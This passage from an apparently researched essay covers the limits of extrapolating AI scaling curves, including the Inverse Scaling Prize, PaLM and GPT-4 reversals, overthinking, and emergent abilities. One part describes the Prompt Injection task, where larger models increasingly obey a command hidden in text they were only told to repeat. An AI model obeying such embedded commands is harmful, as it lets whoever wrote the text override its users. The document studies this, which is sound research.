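This leaves out some less important factors. At the edge of the window, α is 1, so the forecast is about as accurate as the data. α falls to zero where the ellipse crosses the horizontal axis, at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, and the guarantee ends there.

Demanet and Townsend reach this accuracy with an ordinary least-squares polynomial of carefully limited degree. To show that no method can do better, they construct a function that stays within ε of zero throughout the window and then grows at the rate given by the theorem. No method can distinguish this function from zero using the data, so every method must make a large error on at least one of the two.

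Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, describes the same kind of result in terms of digits. If the forecaster knows the function to 10 digits in the window and α is 0.5 at some point beyond it, the data determine about 5 digits there. Trefethen also proves that without the assumption of a maximum size, imperfect data place no limit on the function's value outside the window, however smooth the function is.

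### Where the singularities of a break lie

To apply the theorem to a scaling curve, use log x as the horizontal variable and log(y − a) as the vertical one. The curve has a singularity wherever 1 + (x/d)^(1/f) equals zero, and the nearest of these are at

log x = log d ± iπf

A smooth break has its singularities far from the real axis. As f shrinks, they approach log d from both sides of the axis, leaving the ellipse less room to extend past the break.

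Suppose the fitting window runs from d/200 to d/2, a hundredfold range that ends halfway to the break. The table shows how far past this window the theorem's guarantee extends and how many digits of accuracy the data need for the forecast to have one correct digit at the break. The digit counts ignore constant factors.

| f | End of the guarantee | Digits needed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04d | 39 |
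| 0.25 | 1.2d | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9d | 3.8 |
| 1 | 5.4d | 2.3 |

Measurements with 1% noise are accurate to about two digits, and each further digit takes a hundred times as many runs. A forecaster who assumes only that the curve is smooth therefore might predict a very gradual break but cannot predict a sharp one.

The theorem does not strictly limit someone who fits the formula of Caballero and colleagues. It covers every bounded analytic function in the ellipse, including many that look nothing like scaling curves, such as Demanet and Townsend's worst case. Assuming exactly one break rules out most of the alternatives. This is why 42,000 runs can be enough to detect a break with f = 0.1, although under the theorem, predicting the curve's height there would require 39 digits of accuracy. The extra accuracy comes from the assumption, so the forecast is no more reliable than the assumption.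 If the forecaster allows any number of breaks, most of the advantage disappears.

A forecaster usually can't rule out further breaks at larger scales. If breaks of sharpness f could occur anywhere ahead, their singularities could lie anywhere along two lines at a height of πf above and below the real axis, so the curve is certain to be analytic only in the strip between them. Trefethen finds that extrapolating along a strip is far harder than extrapolating inside a disc, because the number of accurate digits falls exponentially with distance. For a scaling curve, that number falls roughly tenfold each time x grows by a factor of 100^f, which is 10 when f = 0.5, 3.2 when f = 0.25 and 1.6 when f = 0.1. These figures are only a guide, because Trefethen's data lie across the end of the strip, whereas a scaling curve's would lie along its centre.

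Long-range forecasts would be hard even without the singularities. Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, studied functions that have no singularities anywhere and grow no faster than a set rate. For these functions, the distance over which extrapolation works grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the data's accuracy.

### Caballero's reply

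A reader objected online that the smoothly broken power law cannot predict when the next break will occur. Caballero, the first author of the original paper, replied that it can if f is large enough, although this requires a very large number of seeds, and that it cannot if f is small enough.

The calculations above support both halves of the reply. With f = 0.5, one run at each of four scales can be enough to detect a break from halfway, but locating it to within a factor of two takes more than a thousand runs at each scale. With f = 0.1, even detecting the break is impractical for any expensive model. Demanet and Townsend reach a similar conclusion for random noise. They show that averaging can in principle make extrapolation as accurate as desired anywhere short of the ellipse's edge, but that the number of measurements must grow exponentially with the degree of the fitted polynomial,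 which they call "quite prohibitive".

The reply concedes a lot, because Caballero accepts that the formula cannot foresee sharp breaks, which surprise people most. The defence of smooth breaks also depends on using so many seeds that it is practical only for very small networks.

There is a further difficulty, which is that nobody knows the sharpness of the next break in advance. If the data show no trace, there may be no break nearby, or there may be a sharp one just ahead. The forecaster can only rule out breaks of a given size and sharpness within a given distance. For instance, suppose that 100 runs at the largest scale show no trace, with 1% noise per run and the rest of the curve known. At two standard errors, this rules out a break of size 1 over the following ranges:

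- the next 16-fold increase in scale, if f = 0.5;
- the next 3.3-fold increase, if f = 0.25;
- the next 1.5-fold increase, if f = 0.1.

This could be useful to a laboratory that is about to double its model's size and has reason to think that breaks on this kind of curve are gradual. That reason would have to come from other curves, because the current one can't show how sharp a break will be before the break has a visible effect.

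### Predicting when a curve will flatten

Flattening towards a floor is also a kind of break, but it poses almost the opposite difficulty. A power law with a floor, a + b x^(−c), levels off on log-log axes around the scale where b x^(−c) equals a. Algebraically, this is a break with sharpness f = 1/c. Since c is usually small, f is very large, which makes the bend extremely gradual. The floor affects the curve long before it levels off, but over any short range the effect looks almost exactly like a change of slope.

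For example, suppose c = 0.15 and the floor makes up half of the loss in the middle of an eightfold range of scales. Over that range, the curve departs from the straight line between its end points by at most 0.3%. To estimate the floor from such data, a forecaster has to measure this slight curvature.

This helps explain why Lourie and colleagues got such different floors when they fitted curves to independent samples of small runs, even though each sample had 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They conclude that estimates of the floor are not reliable until the curve starts to flatten.

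These 128 runs used different training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, with the random seeds held fixed, and only the best result for each combination of model size and amount of data was kept. The extra runs therefore improve the tuning but don't average out noise as 128 seeds would. Many seeds at the best settings might give steadier floors, but the curvature to be measured would be just as slight.

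Shorter forecasts in the same study worked well. A law fitted to carefully tuned models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the losses at 268 million with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. The data were good enough to extrapolate the trend to models eight times larger, but not to predict where the trend would end.

The choice of floor can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs, one that normalizes the network's internal signals before each main processing step and one that normalizes them after. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, normalizing after appeared to win eventually, at scales beyond those they tested, but when they fitted a shared floor, normalizing before stayed ahead. They favoured normalizing before, partly because it was easier to tune and did better at scales near the data, where the fitted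 laws are most reliable.

Fitting two curves with the same floor can be reasonable, but it is an assumption. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) does this for two designs of models that handle both images and text, on the grounds that the same data and training objective should give both the same lowest possible loss. The paper states that its observations at finite scale do not identify this limit. To check how much the results depended on the floor, the researchers refitted the curves with different values. Lowering the floor reduced every fitted exponent, but even with the floor at 5% of its original value, the exponent for multimodal loss in one of the designs was still about twice the exponent for text. Comparisons between slopes can therefore hold even when the floor is uncertain.

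Ignoring the floor is risky. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from six Pythia language models of different sizes, with and without a floor. Including a floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The paper also warns that subtracting a floor before fitting a straight line requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor, especially at the largest scales, where little loss remains above it.

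A ceiling on a rising curve poses the same problem, including the ceilings of the S-shaped curves that some forecasters fit to AI progress.

When a curve is already flat where the data end, even the direction of the forecast can be in doubt. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch may mean that the curve has nearly finished improving or that it has not yet started. If it has not started, the trace formula still applies, with c₀ = 0. Until the trace rises above the noise, a forecaster who uses only the early points cannot tell a model that will never learn the task from one that is about to.

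## The Inverse Scaling Prize and the larger models that reversed its trends

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that found eleven tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Researchers at Google then ran the tasks on a larger model, and six of the falling curves turned upwards. The prize therefore gives us real curves that people had measured and published before anyone knew how the larger model would perform.

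### The contest

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest had two rounds and attracted 99 submissions. Each entrant supplied at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organizers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded eleven third prizes and nothing higher, in large part because many entries did not show that failure on the task would have serious consequences in practice.

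Entrants could have chosen questions that were hard for GPT-3 in particular, so the organizers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They checked the official answers too, because marking right answers as wrong can produce inverse scaling. Crowd workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

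The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. DeepMind's Chinchilla used the most, about 563 zettaFLOPs (5.63 × 10^23 FLOPs).

The judges wanted curves that fell more or less steadily, so a task was less likely to win if its scores clearly turned back up within the tested range. The winners are therefore weak evidence of how often curves turn in general. They are a hard test for curve fitting, because the judges had filtered out many of the curves that already showed a turn.

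### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by what they thought made larger models do worse.

The first cause they list is a strong prior, where a model relies on text it has memorized instead of following the prompt. In Memo Trap, the model must write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have memorized the saying better and are more likely to end it with "fonder".

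Another cause is unwanted imitation of the training data. In the Modus Tollens task, the model has to say whether the conclusion of a short argument is correct: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion is correct, but people often get this kind of argument wrong, so the training text probably contains many examples of the mistake.

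A task may also contain a distractor, an easier task that a model can do in place of the real one. NeQA adds the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. When asked what a beagle is not a type of, small models choose between "dog" and "pigeon" at random. Larger models can answer the original question, so they choose "dog", as if the "not" were missing.

The last proposed cause is a set of worked examples that are correct but misleading. Hindsight Neglect gives the model ten bets, each labeled as a good or bad decision. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The final question describes a bet that won despite a 94% chance of losing $50 and only a 6% chance of winning $5. Larger models follow the pattern in the examples and answer that taking the bet was a good decision.

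The other seven winners were as follows.

| Task | Proposed cause | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes |
| Redefine | Strong prior | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as π = 462 |
| Prompt Injection | Strong prior | Repeat or capitalize a sentence without obeying a command inside it |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor | End an alternating pattern with the unexpected symbol |
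| Sig Figs | Distractor | Round to significant figures, not decimal places |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor | Choose the piece of information that adds something new |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Solve an equation without copying the answer to the latest example |

### The test on PaLM

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google language models, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and took 2,527 zettaFLOPs to train, about 4.5 times as much as Chinchilla. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each size, except for Prompt Injection, where it shows the loss, so lower is better.

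| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
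| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

As models grew, performance followed a U-shaped curve on six tasks, kept declining on four and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues concluded that inverse scaling does not necessarily continue in larger models.

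That conclusion is sound, but "U-shaped" can overstate the recovery. The largest model did better than the smallest on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, but worse on the other four U-shaped tasks. On NeQA and Memo Trap, the 540B model scored about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The labels also depend on judgement. On Prompt Injection, the loss improved from 2.2 to 1.7 at the largest size, yet the paper counts the task as inverse. The score on Into the Unknown rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 1,824 questions.

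Four model sizes are very few for locating a turn. Google also trained the smallest model on only 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Its training used 0.24 zettaFLOPs, compared with 37 for the 8B model and 290 for the 62B model. The score on Hindsight Neglect was lowest at 8B, but the true low point could be anywhere between the smallest model and the 62B model, a range of about 1,200-fold in compute. With so few points, one wrong score can change the shape of the curve. An early version of the paper reported two U-shaped tasks among the first four winners instead of three, because Wei had accidentally swapped two of the 62B scores.

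There is also only one model of each size, so nobody knows how much another seed would have changed the scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows why this could matter. It trained many small networks on a counting task and found that average accuracy followed a U-shape as the networks got wider, but rose steadily among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy. The U-shape came from changes in how often a run succeeded at all. There is no evidence that this happened with PaLM, but one model per size would not be enough to detect it.

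The prompt also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, all four of the inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. Pattern Match Suppression became U-shaped when the example varied from question to question, but stayed inverse with a single fixed example. When the solved example included its reasoning, the models reasoned step by step, and NeQA scores rose from 53.7% at 1B to 89.0% at 540B. A forecast of when a task's trend will turn therefore has to specify the prompt.

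### GPT-4 and a turn for the worse

GPT-4 produced an even sharper reversal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy on Hindsight Neglect falling across three small GPT-3 models and GPT-3.5, then jumping to 100% for GPT-4. The report also describes how OpenAI used much smaller training runs to accurately forecast GPT-4's loss and its results on most of a set of programming problems. But it says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gives Hindsight Neglect as an example.

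McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4 results for five more tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and it did well on Into the Unknown. Its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed, but it did worse than chance on Memo Trap and worse than every GPT-3 model.

PaLM and GPT-4 had different results on two of the tasks. Performance on Memo Trap had turned upwards with scale in PaLM but was still very poor in GPT-4. Performance on Into the Unknown kept falling with scale in PaLM but recovered in GPT-4. A forecaster who knew exactly where the curve turned for one model family could therefore still have been wrong about another.

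The GPT-4 results don't show how much scale a trend needs before it reverses. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, and it trained some versions further on human feedback. McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors.

The trend on Prompt Injection turned in the opposite direction. In every model series in the contest, the loss improved until about 10^21 training FLOPs and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues think that the smallest models could not even repeat or capitalize a sentence, that models near 10^21 FLOPs could copy the pattern in the examples, and that models trained with more compute followed instructions well enough to obey the command hidden in the text. A forecaster with results from only the smaller models would have expected steady improvement on a task where failure is a security risk.

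Curves can also change direction more than once. McKenzie and colleagues tested an Anthropic model series at 15 points during training. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, jumped after about a billion tokens, and then fell again towards the end of the run.

### What the earlier points could have predicted

Nobody seems to have published a fitted forecast for these tasks before the PaLM results. A curve fitted to the falling scores would probably have kept falling or levelled off. Even a smoothly broken power law would probably have missed the turn, just as it misses a second descent when the data stop too early. With one break, the function also has more constants to fit than the contest had sizes of GPT-3.

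We can use the PaLM scores to check how well a forecaster would have done by looking at the first three model sizes and predicting that each task's score would keep moving in the direction it had moved between 8B and 62B.

- Four tasks were already improving: Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Repetitive Algebra. All four improved again at 540B.
- Six tasks were getting worse: NeQA, Memo Trap, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection. Only Redefine got worse again.
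- Pattern Match Suppression was stuck at zero and stayed there.

The rule worked whenever scores were already rising and almost never when they were falling. On Sig Figs, it would have failed to predict a jump from 26.8% to 59.9%. A more complex formula could hardly have done better, because it would have had only three points to fit, none of them past the point where the trend reversed.

More sizes and more questions would have helped less than one might expect. Consider a simple model of a task like NeQA, with two options per question. Let D be the share of questions on which the language model knows enough to be misled, for example because it knows that a beagle is a dog. It guesses on the others. Let T be the share of the D questions on which it also takes account of the "not". Then

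accuracy = 0.5 + D(T − 0.5)

While T is close to zero, accuracy falls as D rises. Accuracy exceeds 50% once T does. A score of 7.5% could come from either of two models. One has D = 0.85 and T = 0, so it has no grasp of negation and still has some facts to learn. The other has D = 0.9 and T = 0.028, so it has begun to understand negation and its score may be about to rise.

Even if the forecaster knew D exactly, a value of T as small as 0.028 would be hard to detect. It raises accuracy by about 2.5 points, which is less than two standard errors on the contest's 300 NeQA questions.

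Compute does not predict where a trend will turn either. On Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, PaLM was already improving by 62B, and that model used less compute than the largest models in the contest. On Modus Tollens, PaLM 62B scored 57.7%, while the biggest models in the other series used for the prize scored close to zero. The extra compute of the 540B model therefore cannot explain all of the PaLM reversals. Something else about the PaLM family, perhaps its training data, must have made some of the trends turn at a smaller scale.

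### Would the distractor explanation have picked the right tasks?

Understanding the tasks might have predicted the turns better than curve fitting could. Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shape appears when a task contains a distractor task. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and get the answer wrong, while large models do the real task. Opposite trends on easy and hard questions can also add up to a turn.

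The distractor explanation fits NeQA well. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) separately tested whether models could answer the ordinary questions, without the "not", and whether they could tell a negated question from an ordinary one. The table shows results for a series of GPT-3 models with extra training. The last two are later versions of davinci, so the models differ in more than size.

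| Model | Ordinary questions | Recognizing negation | NeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 71% |

Between curie and davinci, the models got much better at the ordinary questions but no better at recognizing negation, so their NeQA scores fell. Once models could recognize negation, the scores rose. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it would not have helped much in forecasting the rise. The negation score was 51% just before it jumped to 95%, so even a direct test of the relevant ability would not have shown that the jump was coming.

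Zhang and colleagues could also change where the trend turned. When they added a hint to the prompt, davinci's negation score rose from 51% to 94%. In another experiment, they trained models to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, and varied the share of training examples that contained a negation. After one pass through the data, the scaling curve for negated sentences was inverse with 0.01% negated examples, U-shaped with 0.1%, and steadily rising with 1%. A forecaster can't work out that share from the early part of a scaling curve.

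The explanation was a poor guide to which tasks would turn on PaLM. Of the four tasks that McKenzie and colleagues put in the distractor group, NeQA and Sig Figs turned, but Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown stayed inverse. Of the seven other tasks, four turned and one improved throughout. McKenzie and colleagues think that misleading examples should also lead to U-shapes, because a capable enough model will work out the real task. If the two tasks with such examples are added to the distractor group, four of its six tasks turned or improved, compared with three of the remaining five.

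The distractor explanation should apply easily to Pattern Match Suppression, where the distractor task is to continue a pattern and the real task is to break it, yet PaLM 540B was right only 0.1% of the time. The trend on Modus Tollens did reverse, even though that task fits the explanation badly. The smallest PaLM model scored 100%, when under the explanation it should have been guessing. This is probably because the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that tended to say yes could get a perfect score without any logic.

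Wei and colleagues propose a distractor for Modus Tollens, which is to give the most likely answer and repeat common human errors. They propose one for each of the other ten tasks too, and describe the list as speculative. But if every task has a distractor, the explanation cannot be used to predict which tasks' trends will reverse.

The remaining tasks may simply have needed larger models, and GPT-4's success on Into the Unknown supports this. That explanation gives a reason to expect that some inverse curves will eventually rise, but it allows the turn to come at any scale. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to predict the scale required for a given task.

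The other model series would have been a better guide. In the contest's results, at least one series showed some upturn on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. PaLM 540B did better than PaLM 62B on all five. Of the other six tasks, only Modus Tollens and Sig Figs had trends that became U-shaped.

This comparison is generous, because it was made after the fact and some of the upturns were slight. Pattern Match Suppression could also count as an early upturn, since some GPT-3 models with extra training scored above zero on it, yet performance on it did not recover with PaLM. Still, the results suggest that a forecaster would have learned more from other models' curves than from the idea of a distractor, although a purely extrapolative method cannot use those curves.

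### Newer models and longer reasoning

Several of the prize tasks are now nearly solved. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2025 on nine of the prize tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers varied the length of that reasoning, which changes test-time compute, the amount of computing a model does while answering. On most of the prize tasks, more reasoning helped or made little difference. Memo Trap was again an exception, because Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with reasoning than without. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, so it does not extend the original curves.

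Gema and colleagues did find inverse scaling with reasoning length on tasks they designed themselves. One task asks a simple counting question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and adds irrelevant probabilities as distractors. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, then compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. With five distractors, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

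In one example, Claude Opus 4 was asked to count a board game and a video game. After long reasoning, it multiplied an irrelevant 13% by 2 and answered 26. On logic puzzles, the same model's accuracy rose with moderate reasoning, fell with more, and then recovered when the researchers asked for even longer reasoning.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many studies have found that accuracy improves with reasoning length up to a peak and then declines. Some unnecessary reasoning is merely wasteful, though, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes it from reasoning that makes the answer worse.

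The position of the peak depends on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking set in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Someone who knows these results can expect a peak and roughly guess where it lies, but that guess comes from other curves. Extrapolation is also less necessary here, because letting a model reason for longer takes far less compute than training a larger one.

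Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some ordinary tests. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that handle both images and text. They found inverse scaling in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), each between two models from the same family on one type of question. On a jigsaw task, for instance, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 84% and a 30-billion-parameter one scored 60%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but the pattern also appeared among models without this design.

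Of the affected curves, 87% changed direction at least once instead of falling throughout. This is partly because Saxena and colleagues included any curve that dipped between two models, if the dip passed their thresholds. They treat their significance tests as exploratory for the same reason.

Some of these failures may have a simple remedy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 percentage points and cut the gap from 44 points to 15. Hakim selected the problems because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have narrowed the gap somewhat. But the size of the improvement and the small models' nearly unchanged scores still suggest that long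 answers contributed to the large models' errors.

One newly found case of inverse scaling involves predicting where a trend will break. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities whose accelerating growth might suddenly stop. In one experiment, they simulated 50 epidemics in which a public-health intervention eventually made cases fall. They gave the models 60 steps of the rise as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of possible values for up to 210 steps ahead.

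More capable models tended to make worse forecasts. The rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality was −0.62, where −1 would mean that every more capable model did worse. When the numbers grew linearly before the fall, the correlation was +0.61. The stronger models recognized exponential growth better and extended it further in the upper part of their forecast range, which was far too high when growth stopped.

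Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models had the relevant knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the price trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

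## Flat benchmark scores: two attempts to predict the rise

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered MMLU results for three families of language models. Models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOPs did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOPs did far better.

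"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It argues that, by this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the results of smaller models. Two research groups have since tried to forecast rises like the one on MMLU, and both had to collect data beyond the overall scores.

### How little a plateau reveals

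A forecaster can learn little from a chance-level score except that the rise has not happened yet. The table gives original calculations for a hypothetical four-option test whose error rate starts at 75% and follows a smoothly broken power law, with a floor of zero and a single break of size 1 at scale d. It shows how far accuracy has risen above 25% before the break, and how many test questions it takes to detect the gain at two standard errors.

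| Scale | Gain, f = 0.5 | Questions needed | Gain, f = 0.25 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 7.9 points | 120 | 1.1 points | 5,900 |
| d/4 | 2.2 points | 1,500 | 0.07 points | 1.4 million |
| d/10 | 0.37 points | 54,000 | 0.002 points | 2.1 billion |

Suppose the test has 10,000 questions and the break has a sharpness of f = 0.25. If the largest model scores 25%, the forecaster can rule out a break at twice that model's scale. But a break at four or forty times that scale would produce practically the same scores as no break.

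People have also mistaken a plateau for a permanent limit. Word in Context is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, did no better than chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. As Wei, Tay and colleagues point out, PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs without a major design change.

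*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also found that an ability's own curve was flat before the ability appeared and gave no sign of when it would appear. That paper and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead base their forecasts on signals inside the network.

### Where smoother scores help

Some plateaus come from the way researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring method explains most claims of emergence. When an answer counts only if all its tokens are right, steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score, even though the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

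They tested the argument on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

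They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For Google's LaMDA models, the sudden rises disappeared under the Brier score, where lower is better. This score takes the difference between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then squares these differences and adds them up.

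The case is convincing for arithmetic. Guessing a four-digit sum almost never works, so even one right answer is informative. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer right in 3,000 questions. On a four-option test, detecting a gain of 0.1 percentage points over guessing takes about 750,000 questions.

Smoother scores have helped less on multiple-choice exams. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted their task scores against pretraining loss, their loss on general text. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. On the two exams, the turning point remained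 when the researchers measured the probability of the right option or the Brier score.

The Brier score improved during the plateau, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25%. A model that puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. It can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from lower confidence in this way.

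Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes had about the same task scores at the same loss. A forecaster who knew that MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 could therefore use an ordinary scaling law for loss to estimate how large a model must be to reach that point. But Du and colleagues found the 2.2 figure by watching scores rise, and it applies only to their training data and tokenizer.

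In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where predictability is lost. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer among everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this quantity's correlation with training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they used only the listed options' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score then made almost no difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

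Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is hard to forecast from the probability of the right answer alone, because it also depends on how the model spreads the rest over the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer 40% is correct if it divides the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, but incorrect if it puts the whole 60% on one of them. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question too. For any given probability of the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

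So a smoother metric can reveal progress without showing when that progress will affect the score people care about. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already found this on six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy was still flat, but they could not use that improvement to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

Differences between seeds also cause jumps, and a smoother metric may not remove them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, small networks trained on addition still fell into separate clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

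Researchers still disagree about how sudden these rises are (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of thousands of models on a public leaderboard, in which none of twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, showed the classic sharp transition. But pooling models with different designs and training data could blur a rise that is sharp within one model family. In either case, a forecaster needs to know when the rise will start, and a gradual rise can be as hard to foresee from a plateau as a sudden one.

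### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes behind a flat benchmark score by grouping the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions followed a U-shape, as it did on several Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Performance on easy questions followed an inverted U and then improved steadily. The two patterns at first offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions started to improve again.

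The two groups could cancel this neatly if a family of models cannot yet answer the test's questions but shares a bias, such as picking the longest option. The models would do well on questions where the longest option happens to be right and badly on the others, and their average would stay near 25%. If the bias grew stronger with scale, scores on the "easy" questions would rise and scores on the "hard" ones would fall by matching amounts. These early changes would not indicate when the models will become able to answer the questions.

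Wu and Lo turned their finding into a forecasting procedure called Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Divide the questions into an easy group and a hard group.
2. Using only models below a cutoff in training compute, fit a separate polynomial to each group's performance. The measure of performance is a continuous score based on the probability of the right option.
3. Extend both polynomials past the cutoff and combine them into a forecast for the whole test, which lies between the two.
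4. Convert the forecast score into accuracy.

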